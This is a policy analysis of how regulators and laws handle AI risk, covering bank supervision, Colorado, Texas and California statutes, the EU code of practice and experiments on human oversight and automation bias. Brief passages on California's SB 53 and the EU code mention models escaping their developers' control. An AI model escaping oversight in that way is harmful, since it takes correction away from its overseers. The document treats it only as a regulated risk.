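The loan officer is "in the loop" and the employee who monitors refunds is "on the loop". Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that being "on the loop" requires authority and a "practical ability to intervene". If the agent issued 3,000 refunds an hour and the employee could check only 60, she would have authority over all of them but could not catch most individual errors. The bank would need to alert her to unusual patterns, or limit how much the agent could refund before somebody checked.

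#### Records an examiner might ask for

The framework describes records that a bank may keep, without requiring any of them. For the loan agent, an examiner might ask to see:

- what the agent may and may not do, which data and systems it can use, and when a person must review its work or suspend it
- an inventory entry that names its owner and describes its autonomy and monitoring
- the bank's assessment of the consequences if it fails
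- test results, including whether staff can contain a failure and carry on lending without the agent
- internal reports on incidents, exceptions to controls and compensation for customers.

An examiner could use these records to check the bank's claims about its oversight. If the bank said that loan officers reviewed every refusal, but its logs showed that they approved each one within four seconds, the examiner would have good reason to doubt the claim.

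### Supervision as a form of enforcement

Voluntary guidance has more influence when it comes from a supervisor. Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now discuss AI in every routine bank examination. Examiners press banks about riskier uses such as lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. So far they have mainly gathered facts and have not required particular practices.

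Bank regulators don't need an AI statute to act on AI risks. The OCC can act against any "unsafe or unsound" banking practice, and existing fair lending and consumer protection laws apply whether a person or a program refuses a loan. Banks also deal with the same supervisor year after year, which gives them a reason to fix weaknesses before the OCC issues a formal order.

Informal expectations can also become formal ones. In 2010 the OCC began telling large banks, through ordinary supervision, that it had "heightened expectations" for how they managed risk. In 2014 it adopted these expectations as formal guidelines with minimum standards, under a law that lets it require a bank to submit a plan for correcting failures. The AI framework could become formal in the same way, although the OCC has not announced that it intends to do this.

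An opinion article in American Banker warns banks not to rely too much on the word "guidance". It notes that the GAO classified the regulators' 2011 guidance on model risk as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, a law that lets Congress overturn agency rules. The classification is limited evidence for the warning, because that law defines "rule" broadly and the classification does not make guidance enforceable in court. The article is more convincing on the practical point that examiners will keep asking how a bank controls its AI, even where no document specifies the right answer.

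Supervision has its own weaknesses. Examiners may lack the expertise to challenge a bank's technical staff, and a bank can cite the OCC's explicit disclaimers to resist an examiner who treats a suggestion as a requirement. The OCC is also mainly concerned with the soundness of banks. An AI agent that wrongly refuses 50 good customers may cost a large bank very little, so an examiner who focuses on financial risk could overlook the refusals unless they also break consumer law.

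| | M-25-21 | OCC framework |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text binding? | Yes, on agencies | No |
| Who decides whether a safeguard is necessary? | OMB, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver | The bank, though an examiner may challenge it |
| Who checks? | The agency, OMB and inspectors general | OCC examiners |
| What happens after a failure? | The agency must stop using the system, but M-25-21 sets no penalty | Criticism from examiners and, for unsafe practices or breaches of other laws, a formal order |
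| What can the public see? | Inventories and summaries of waivers | Very little, since examination findings are normally confidential |

A bank faces a more independent check than an agency, because its examiner does not work for it. An agency has clearer duties, but mostly its own staff decide whether it has met them. OMB can demand evidence, but it also wants agencies to adopt AI faster. Affected people cannot easily enforce these duties themselves, because OMB says that M-25-21 "does not create rights or obligations for the public". A veteran could read that the department had waived a safeguard but probably could not use the memorandum to make a court restore it.

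Both instruments are also easy to change, because revisions don't need a vote in Congress. M-25-21 replaced the previous administration's memorandum about a year after it was issued, and the OCC calls its framework a "living document" that it intends to update regularly.

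## Laws that rely on a company's own risk plan

A bank examiner can criticise a bank's plan for managing AI, but the plan has no legal effect. Several state laws do give companies' plans legal effect. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies to run a risk management programme, and would have presumed that those complying with the act had taken reasonable care. Texas protects some companies that follow a recognised framework. California penalises the largest AI developers if they break the safety promises they publish. These laws leave most of the plan's content to the company, so people's protection depends on what the company promises and whether anyone checks that it keeps those promises.

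### Colorado's 2024 act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) dealt with algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment or impact caused by using an AI system. It covered systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people in fields such as hiring and lending. A deployer, such as an employer using the job-screening tool, had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination.

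The employer also had to run a programme to identify, document and mitigate those risks. The programme had to be "reasonable", considering NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent, as well as the employer's size, the kind of system and the sensitivity of the data. The act did not require a certificate. An employer with 60 staff could have had a simpler programme than a national bank. Deployers with fewer than 50 staff were exempt from this duty if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data.

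To support the programme, the employer also had to assess the tool's impact every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. Each assessment had to record any foreseeable risk of discrimination and what the employer had done about it. The employer also had to check yearly that the tool was not discriminating, and notify the state's attorney general within 90 days if it discovered that the tool had discriminated.

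An employer that did all this gained a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. If the tool unfairly rejected older applicants, the attorney general would have had to prove that the employer was careless despite its programme. The presumption applied only in the attorney general's cases, so a rejected applicant who sued under an ordinary discrimination law would not have faced it.

A company that had broken the act had a separate defence if it discovered and cured the violation through user feedback, an internal review or red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail). It also had to be "otherwise in compliance" with NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with another suitable framework. The act named the two documents as alternatives for the risk programme but joined them with "and" for the defence. It did not explain how to prove compliance with NIST's framework, which contains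 no requirements.

Colorado's act referred to the "latest version" of NIST's framework, so a federal revision would have changed the act's standard without a vote in Colorado. This was awkward for a law about discrimination, because the White House has told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion.

If the tool contributed to a rejection, the law required the employer to offer an appeal that allowed for human review where technically feasible. The only other exception was when an appeal would not be in the person's interest, for example because a delay could endanger their life.

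### What Colorado requires instead

Colorado's 2024 act never took effect. The state first postponed it from February to June 2026, and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, then said he would not enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, after the AI company xAI challenged the act. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation, reflected in the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's delay of its own rules.

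The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. xAI's lawsuit could still delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management programme | Required | Not required |
| Impact assessment | Every year and after substantial modifications | Not required |
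| Notice to the person | Before the decision, and reasons after an adverse one | Before the decision, and an explanation within 30 days of an adverse one |
| Human review | Where technically feasible | Where "commercially reasonable" |
| Legal benefit of compliance | Presumption of reasonable care | None under other laws |

Colorado thus dropped the company's risk plan but kept the human review, which the new act defines much more carefully. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and know the tool's limitations and the main factors behind its output. The reviewer must not "default to the system output". The EU AI Act requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, whereas Colorado's definition excludes a review in which the reviewer gives in to it.

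However, a person must ask for this review after an adverse decision, and is entitled to it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If the tool helps an employer reject 760 applicants and 76 of them ask for a review, the reviews would take about 25 hours at 20 minutes each. A small charity might argue that this is commercially unreasonable, but a large employer could hardly make the same argument.

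The attorney general must adopt rules to clarify this by 1 January 2027. The law firm Seyfarth says the August draft requires that, where feasible, the reviewer be independent of the original decision-maker and able to do the review without the tool's help. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* says the draft presumes a review is due when someone suffers a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need. A family refused housing would therefore have a stronger claim to a review than someone refused a store card.

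*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, argues that parts of the October draft go beyond the statute and asks for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. Weiser's office has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw notes that this statement does not bind future decisions. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked for stronger rules.

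Even if a recruiter makes the final choice, Colorado's act applies if the tool's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking the applicants. California's new privacy rules on automated decisions start on the same day. By contrast, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) says these rules do not apply if a person who understands the output analyses it alongside other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. Most of Colorado's act does not apply to the X-ray software because medical devices under federal oversight are exempt.

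The act also limits how companies can pass on risk. ISO 31000 lists sharing risk by contract as a treatment option, but Colorado will void a contract term that makes the screening company pay for the employer's unlawful discrimination, or makes the employer pay for the screening company's. Both can still buy insurance.

Enforcement may be limited. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and must normally give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. Companies that violate the act knowingly or repeatedly can lose this grace period. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

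### The Texas safe harbour

Texas does not require private companies to write a risk plan. Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* describes how legislators pared back a bill, introduced in December 2024, that would have regulated high-risk systems extensively. The resulting Responsible AI Governance Act (Texas Legislature, *H.B. No. 149*), in force since January 2026, mainly prohibits certain intentional misuses of AI.

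For example, nobody may develop or deploy an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate". A disparate impact, meaning a much worse result for one group, does not by itself prove that intent. If the screening tool rejected twice as many older applicants as younger ones, the attorney general would need further evidence, such as an email asking the developers to keep older people out.

The safe harbour protects a company that discovers a violation in one of several ways, including testing or feedback from others. It also covers discovery through an internal review, but only if the company "substantially complies" with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. On the most natural reading, a company relying on this last route must show three things:

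- It found the violation itself.
- It found the violation through an internal review process.
- It substantially complied with a recognised framework.

Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA* describes the protection more broadly than some other lawyers do, listing substantial compliance with a framework as a defence by itself, separate from discovering a violation. That reading would help a company whose violation was first revealed by a newspaper. But the legislature put the reference to frameworks in the list of ways to discover a violation, so a company would be unwise to rely on the broader reading.

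Colorado's 2024 defence required a company to discover and cure a violation, but the Texas safe harbour mentions only discovery. Read literally, it could protect a company that found discrimination and let it continue for three months. A court would probably resist that result, and continuing after the discovery could itself be evidence of intent to discriminate.

"Substantially complies" is harder still to apply, because the act does not define it. NIST's profile for generative AI contains around 200 optional actions. One company might adopt 150 but leave out those on testing for bias, while another adopts 60 that include every action relevant to its product. If compliance were measured by the number of actions adopted, the first company would rank higher, although the second has probably done more to prevent discrimination. The act also does not specify whether a company must have followed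 the framework when the violation began or only when it found the violation, or whether the whole company must comply or only the team responsible for the system.

A company could reduce this uncertainty by obtaining an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers the system in question, since the standard should count as another recognised framework. A company whose software does not generate content has another reason to use a different framework, because much of NIST's generative AI profile would be irrelevant to that software.

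Many companies may never need the safe harbour. The act already presumes that a company used reasonable care, and the attorney general cannot sue if the company cures the violation within 60 days of a notice, documents how it did so and changes its policies. Penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation that the company doesn't cure and $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one, plus up to $40,000 a day if the violation continues.

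Rejected job applicants may have trouble getting an investigation started. The act provides an online complaint form for consumers and lets the attorney general demand information after receiving a complaint that way. But the act's definition of "consumer" excludes people acting in an employment context, an exclusion that arguably covers job applicants.

### California's duty to keep a published promise

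California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

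The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons such as biological ones, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The law therefore doesn't cover a hiring tool that treats thousands of applicants unfairly, no matter how powerful its model is.

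The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds for recognising dangerous capabilities, the developer's safeguards, its use of outside assessors, its cybersecurity, and the risks of using models internally. But the developer only has to describe its approach to each topic. It chooses the thresholds and safeguards itself, and it could arguably write that it seldom uses outside assessors.

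Once a promise is in the framework, however, it binds the developer. Suppose a developer writes that it will not release a model able to help a novice make a dangerous virus until outside biologists have tested the safeguards. If it releases such a model without the test, the state can penalise it without proving that anyone was harmed or that the test was necessary. If the developer had promised only "appropriate safeguards", the state would find it much harder to prove that the promise was broken.

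Developers can also change their promises. After a material modification, a developer has 30 days to publish the new framework with a justification, and the law sets no standard for that justification. The developer could therefore drop the promise about biologists, release the model the next day and publish its reasons almost a month later. Customers and journalists could then criticise the decision, but the release would not have broken the framework in force that day.

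Several provisions make breaches easier to discover. With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and send the office summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework. The law also protects whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to compare the published framework with what happens inside the company.

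California legislators considered stricter rules before passing SB 53. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* says that initial proposals would have mandated a "kill switch" for certain AI. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The final law contains neither requirement, and another Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as "very light-touch". The legislature also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, so one violation would cost a developer with $500 million in annual revenue at most 0.2% of that revenue.

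### The EU code of practice

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks from such models. The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that describes one way to do this. Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show by other means that it meets the same duties.

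Under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories write a framework, as in California, but the code is more specific about its contents. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one, they define in advance how much risk they will accept, normally by setting measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They must also allow a safety margin, because tests can underestimate what a model can do.

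A provider might set one level at the point where a model can give a chemistry graduate useful help with a known weapon, and a higher level where it can give a novice the same help. The provider would specify the tests for each level and the safeguards the model needs before reaching it. The code suggests safeguards such as filtering the training data, monitoring use and releasing a model to a few users first, but leaves the choice to the provider.

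Signatories' firmest commitment under the code is to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. NIST gives similar advice to stop, but ignoring it has no consequences. Signatories also commit to independent outside evaluations, unless their model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

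The provider still writes its own risk acceptability criteria, much as it does for high-risk systems under Article 9. But it has to justify them to the Commission's AI Office, which receives the framework and a report on each model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching the Act, the same maximum as for a breach of Article 9. Breaking a commitment does not automatically breach the Act, though a signatory would find it hard to explain.

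| | What the rule fixes | What the company decides | Legal effect of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 act | A programme, yearly assessments, human review on appeal | How to reduce discrimination, within reason | Helped to show reasonable care |
| Texas | Bans on certain intentional misuses | Whether to have a plan at all | May protect a company that finds its own violation |
| California, SB 53 | Ten topics, publication, incident reports | Thresholds, safeguards and acceptable risk | Breaking it is a violation |
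| EU code of practice | Four risks, criteria set in advance, no release if risk is unacceptable | The level of acceptable risk and most safeguards | Evidence of compliance with the AI Act |

### New York City's record

These laws are too new to have a track record, but New York City's Local Law 144, which imposes a related duty, has one. It covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for race and sex bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The law doesn't require the employer to fix any bias found in the audit, although other discrimination laws still apply. The city began enforcement in July 2023, with fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation.

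In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites and job postings of 391 employers to test whether job seekers could find these disclosures. The students found audit results from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

The 95% of employers that published no audit did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have decided that their tools did not "substantially" assist a decision. If only 40 of the 391 used tools that the law covers, then 18 published audits would be a compliance rate of 45%. Outsiders cannot calculate the true rate because employers decide for themselves whether the law applies and need not publish their reasons. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because a missing audit does not show whether the employer broke the law.

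Almost all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, the level below which a common rule of thumb flags possible discrimination. The tools may have been fair, or employers with bad results may have stopped using them or decided not to publish. The study could not distinguish between these explanations.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a report on the city's enforcement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

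The comparison of the 32 companies is the stronger evidence, because both reviews covered the same employers. The auditors did not establish that all 17 were real violations, but even if half were not, the department would still have missed most of the real ones. The small number of complaints is unsurprising, since applicants who receive no notice seldom know that software ranked them.

### Paperwork and enforceable promises

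Critics can use this record to argue that such laws reward paperwork. A company can prove that a document exists far more easily than a regulator can prove that the document changed anything. Under the Texas safe harbour, an employer could spend most of its budget on matching its policies to a framework and very little on testing whether its tool is fair. Experience with Local Law 144 suggests that companies may not even produce the paperwork if nobody checks for it.

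The case for relying on a company's own risk plan is strongest for frontier models. Regulators don't know which safeguards the next model will need, and a rule written today could be out of date within months. Developers know more, and several had published safety frameworks before any law required them. Under SB 53, a developer that quietly drops a safety test risks a penalty, when it would otherwise have risked mainly embarrassment. The law also protects employees who report the change.

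Penalising companies for breaking their promises gives them a reason to promise less. A careful developer that commits to five precise tests can be penalised for missing any of them, while a competitor that promises only "appropriate testing" runs almost no risk of a violation. The EU code handles this better than SB 53 because signatories must define measurable criteria and so cannot keep every commitment vague, although they still choose the numbers.

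New York's experience with Local Law 144 shows a problem with enforcement more than with risk plans. The law requires an audit and a notice, not a risk plan, and the city had few ways to learn of violations. California's incident reports, regular summaries and whistleblowers should give its attorney general much better information. Texas has little of this, and a company there can legally ignore every framework.

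Colorado's new act relies on telling people about a decision and letting them ask a person to reconsider it. It doesn't require a risk plan, so it avoids the problem of vague plans. The right to ask for a review helps an applicant who recognises a mistake and uses it, but the employer has no duty to look for a pattern across all 760 rejections. For applicants who do ask, the benefit depends on whether the reviewer notices what the software got wrong.

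## Whether human oversight catches errors

Experiments show that people catch some of an AI system's errors. But they also accept errors they would probably have avoided without the system, and they sometimes overrule it when it is right. How well they do depends heavily on whether they can check its output themselves.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, as when a radiologist leaves an urgent scan at the bottom of the queue because the software put it there. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, often results from too many false alarms.

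### People and AI working together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations. Combinations tended to outperform the better of the two when people were better at the task than the AI, and to underperform it when the AI was better. Most of these experiments predate the wide use of language models. They also measured overall performance, but an overseer who slightly lowers the average score could still prevent a few disasters.

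Later results are mixed. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in Wisconsin of a tool that advises judges on bail. The tool's recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, but replacing the judge with the tool would have made them worse. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 American doctors each had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. Doctors with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

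Doctors who know how to use a model may benefit more. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a randomised trial with 60 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on these models. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a summary of a talk at a Saudi university, puts the improvement at 27.5 percentage points. This large gain mainly shows that good advice helps, but an overseer also has to reject bad advice.

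### Recruiters and lenders with a discriminatory AI

The largest test of whether human oversight guards against discrimination comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the people they chose had done more sums or repaid more.

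About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received them from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

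The warning seems to have had little effect, because participants followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. They did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant far above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Yet the generic AI made them less likely to choose Italians.

The generic AI also moved choices towards men, though the published accounts differ on how far. Without AI, participants had somewhat favoured women. The conference paper reports that the generic AI turned this into discrimination against women, but a passage in the fuller report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), reports only that it reduced the disadvantage for men. The result on nationality is therefore more secure.

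The overseers also had their own biases. German participants remained biased against Italians even when they used the fair AI, which did not take nationality into account. Bankers with the generic AI earned about 110 points per loan, but would have earned 120 by following its recommendations. This gap may be somewhat exaggerated, since the researchers did not test the AI on a separate set of applicants.

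In follow-up interviews, 13 of the participants said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Thirteen volunteers are too few to represent the profession, but their answers suggest that an employer's instructions may matter more than an on-screen warning.

People often followed a biased AI's hiring recommendations in a University of Washington experiment. The 528 participants repeatedly chose three of five candidates to interview, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Four of the five were equally qualified, and their names or affiliations signalled their race. Without AI, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. With a race-biased AI, they chose its preferred candidates up to 90% of the time, according to *BiasLab*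 (2026). Bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations.

The candidates' equal qualifications may explain some of the difference from the European results. If four people are equally good, the employer loses nothing by accepting the AI's choice of three, and no single shortlist looks wrong. The bias becomes visible only across many shortlists, which supports Baum and Laux's suggestion that somebody outside the team review overall patterns.

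### Doctors with wrong advice

Training in AI does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. They diagnosed six written cases and could use or ignore advice from ChatGPT-4o. One group received error-free advice. The other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases and scored 14 percentage points lower overall. If the groups did equally well on the three cases where both had correct advice, the second group scored about 28 points lower on the other three.

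KAUST describes the 14 points as a drop relative to doctors without assistance, but the trial's abstract compares doctors given wrong advice with doctors given error-free advice. Those given wrong advice also missed the benefit of good advice, so the trial alone does not show that they would have done better without the model. A simulated study of 223 health professionals is more informative on this point. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that correct advice greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect advice made their decisions less accurate than they had been with no AI.

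Radiologists are just as susceptible. In an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists received suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product while rating mammograms for signs of cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of such studies, gives the results.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
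|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong, which shows that expertise is only partial protection. But the researchers had invented the suggestions, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong. A real product with that error rate would probably lose its users' trust within days, so these percentages don't predict how often a working radiologist would be misled.

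Some evidence from real practice is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which some specialists received a chatbot's report on a patient before the consultation. The researchers found no systematic difference in diagnosis, tests or treatment between these doctors' notes and those of doctors without a report. This is good evidence that the doctors did not simply copy the chatbot. It is weaker evidence of whether they would catch a serious mistake, because the researchers did not plant errors for them to find.

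*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) concludes that human oversight makes AI-assisted social science reliable. It compares two research systems that used the same language model, one in which people had to approve certain stages and one that ran without human approval. But the experiment did not measure how long the approvers spent or how they paid attention, so it gives little guidance on how to organise oversight.

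### When overseers succeed

Human oversight worked when a risk-scoring tool failed at a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff used the tool's scores to help decide which reports to investigate, and a fault made it display some wrong ones. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff had also heard the caller and could look up the family's records, so a wrong score could conflict with the other evidence.

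An overseer needs this kind of independent information. A recruiter who sees only a score of 42 cannot tell that it should have been 81. If she also has the application, she may notice that the tool overlooked ten years of relevant work. An explanation from the system is a poor substitute. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task from scratch. If X-ray software highlights a shadow on a lung, the radiologist can look at that spot in seconds. A fluent paragraph of reasoning about a rare disease may take longer to check, so a doctor may accept it without doing so.

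Feedback helps overseers only if they can learn from it. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Recruiters seldom get feedback on the applicants they reject.

If a proper check takes five minutes, a recruiter can make at most 96 in an eight-hour day. If her employer gives her 400 applications in a day, she can't properly check most of them. The employer could instead give her a random sample plus the borderline cases, and say openly that nobody reviews the rest.

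Overseers who have the authority to overrule a tool must also be allowed to be wrong sometimes. If an employer asked for a written reason only when a recruiter overruled the tool, agreeing with it would be quicker and safer for her. The records would still be useful, and Gaudeul and colleagues recommend letting overseers justify their overrides. Asking for a short reason in a random sample of all decisions would avoid favoring agreement, but it would create more paperwork.

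Financial incentives can have the same effect. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the discriminatory generic AI was also the more accurate predictor, so participants who wanted to maximise their earnings had a reason to follow it. A recruiter whose bonus depends on filling vacancies quickly has a similar reason to accept a shortlist without checking it for unfairness. Overseers should not gain from agreeing with the system, so they will often need to come from outside the team that benefits from its speed.

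*Trusting the Tool* lists methods that reduce over-reliance, including asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation. If a hospital hid the software's ranking until the radiologist had given her own, it would lose most of the time the software was meant to save, so it might do this only for a sample of scans or for patients the software is known to work poorly for.

### Overseeing a system that outperforms its overseer

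Catching errors is harder when the system is better at the task than the person checking it. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that diagnoses cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced it, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the main results.

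| Simulated cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The study compared the AI with individual doctors. No doctor reviewed the AI's diagnoses, so the results don't measure how many of its mistakes a reviewer would have caught. The study also did not include specialist teams or measure patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital, but it won't test oversight either, because researchers will compare the AI's assessments with doctors' independent ones. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that a model from another company, OpenAI, has also shown an advantage, matching and often outperforming doctors in experiments that included actual emergency department cases.

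Suppose a doctor reviewed 100 of the complex cases, of which the AI had diagnosed 83 correctly. If she replaced its diagnosis with her own whenever they disagreed, accuracy would fall from 83% to her own 36%. If she intervened more selectively and corrected five of its 17 mistakes, she would have to leave 78 of its 83 correct diagnoses (about 94%) unchanged just to keep accuracy at 83%. This gets harder as the AI improves. If it diagnosed 98 of the 100 cases correctly, spoiling two of those diagnoses would cancel out the benefit of correcting both its mistakes.

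These sums give every mistake the same weight. A doctor who spoils three diagnoses of minor conditions but stops one fatal prescription has probably done more good than harm. She may also have information the AI lacks, for example that the blood sample came from another patient. And checking a diagnosis can be easier than making one. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease may be able to confirm it with one test.

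For such systems, a disagreement is therefore a better reason to investigate than to override. When the doctor and the AI differ, the hospital could order another test or ask a specialist, and reserve overrides for defined situations such as missing data or a dangerous treatment. It would also need to follow outcomes across many patients. Researchers have not solved the problem of helping people oversee an AI that they know is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of people judging an AI's answers, calls this task "non-trivial".

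The stop button is still worth keeping, because even a doctor who diagnoses less accurately than the AI can see when it has frozen or is giving every patient the same answer.

### Green's argument that oversight can legitimise flawed systems

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that the evidence shows people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, so the policies fail to protect the public. Green argues that the policies also do harm, because an agency can answer criticism of a faulty or controversial algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. The algorithm stays in use, and when it causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

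Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead. Walter (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about the AI Act, arguing that human overseers should be used only where they have proved effective at preventing harm in the case at hand.

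The experiments since 2021 mostly support Green's premise, though the Allegheny staff and the Wisconsin judge show that people are not always poor overseers. Under Green's proposal, somebody must decide how many errors an overseer has to catch, and an agency that designs its own test can make it easy. Testing also takes time, during which people remain subject to the old process. If officials working alone wrongly refused one family in five and a tool wrongly refused one in ten, delaying the tool would leave more families wrongly refused, even if its oversight was weak.

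A different reply is that catching errors is only one purpose of oversight. It also gives people someone who must answer for a decision and to whom they can appeal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a "tracing" condition, which requires that a system's behaviour be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. A family refused housing can ask that person for reasons, present a missing payslip and go to court if the answer is poor, options that a statistical report on the algorithm's accuracy does not give them.

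Appeals also avoid some of the weaknesses the experiments found. The applicant tells the reviewer where to look and may supply information the system never had. The reviewer handles one disputed case instead of watching hundreds that are mostly correct. But appeals help only people who ask for them, as under Colorado's new act, and a reviewer who can see the original score may still defer to it.

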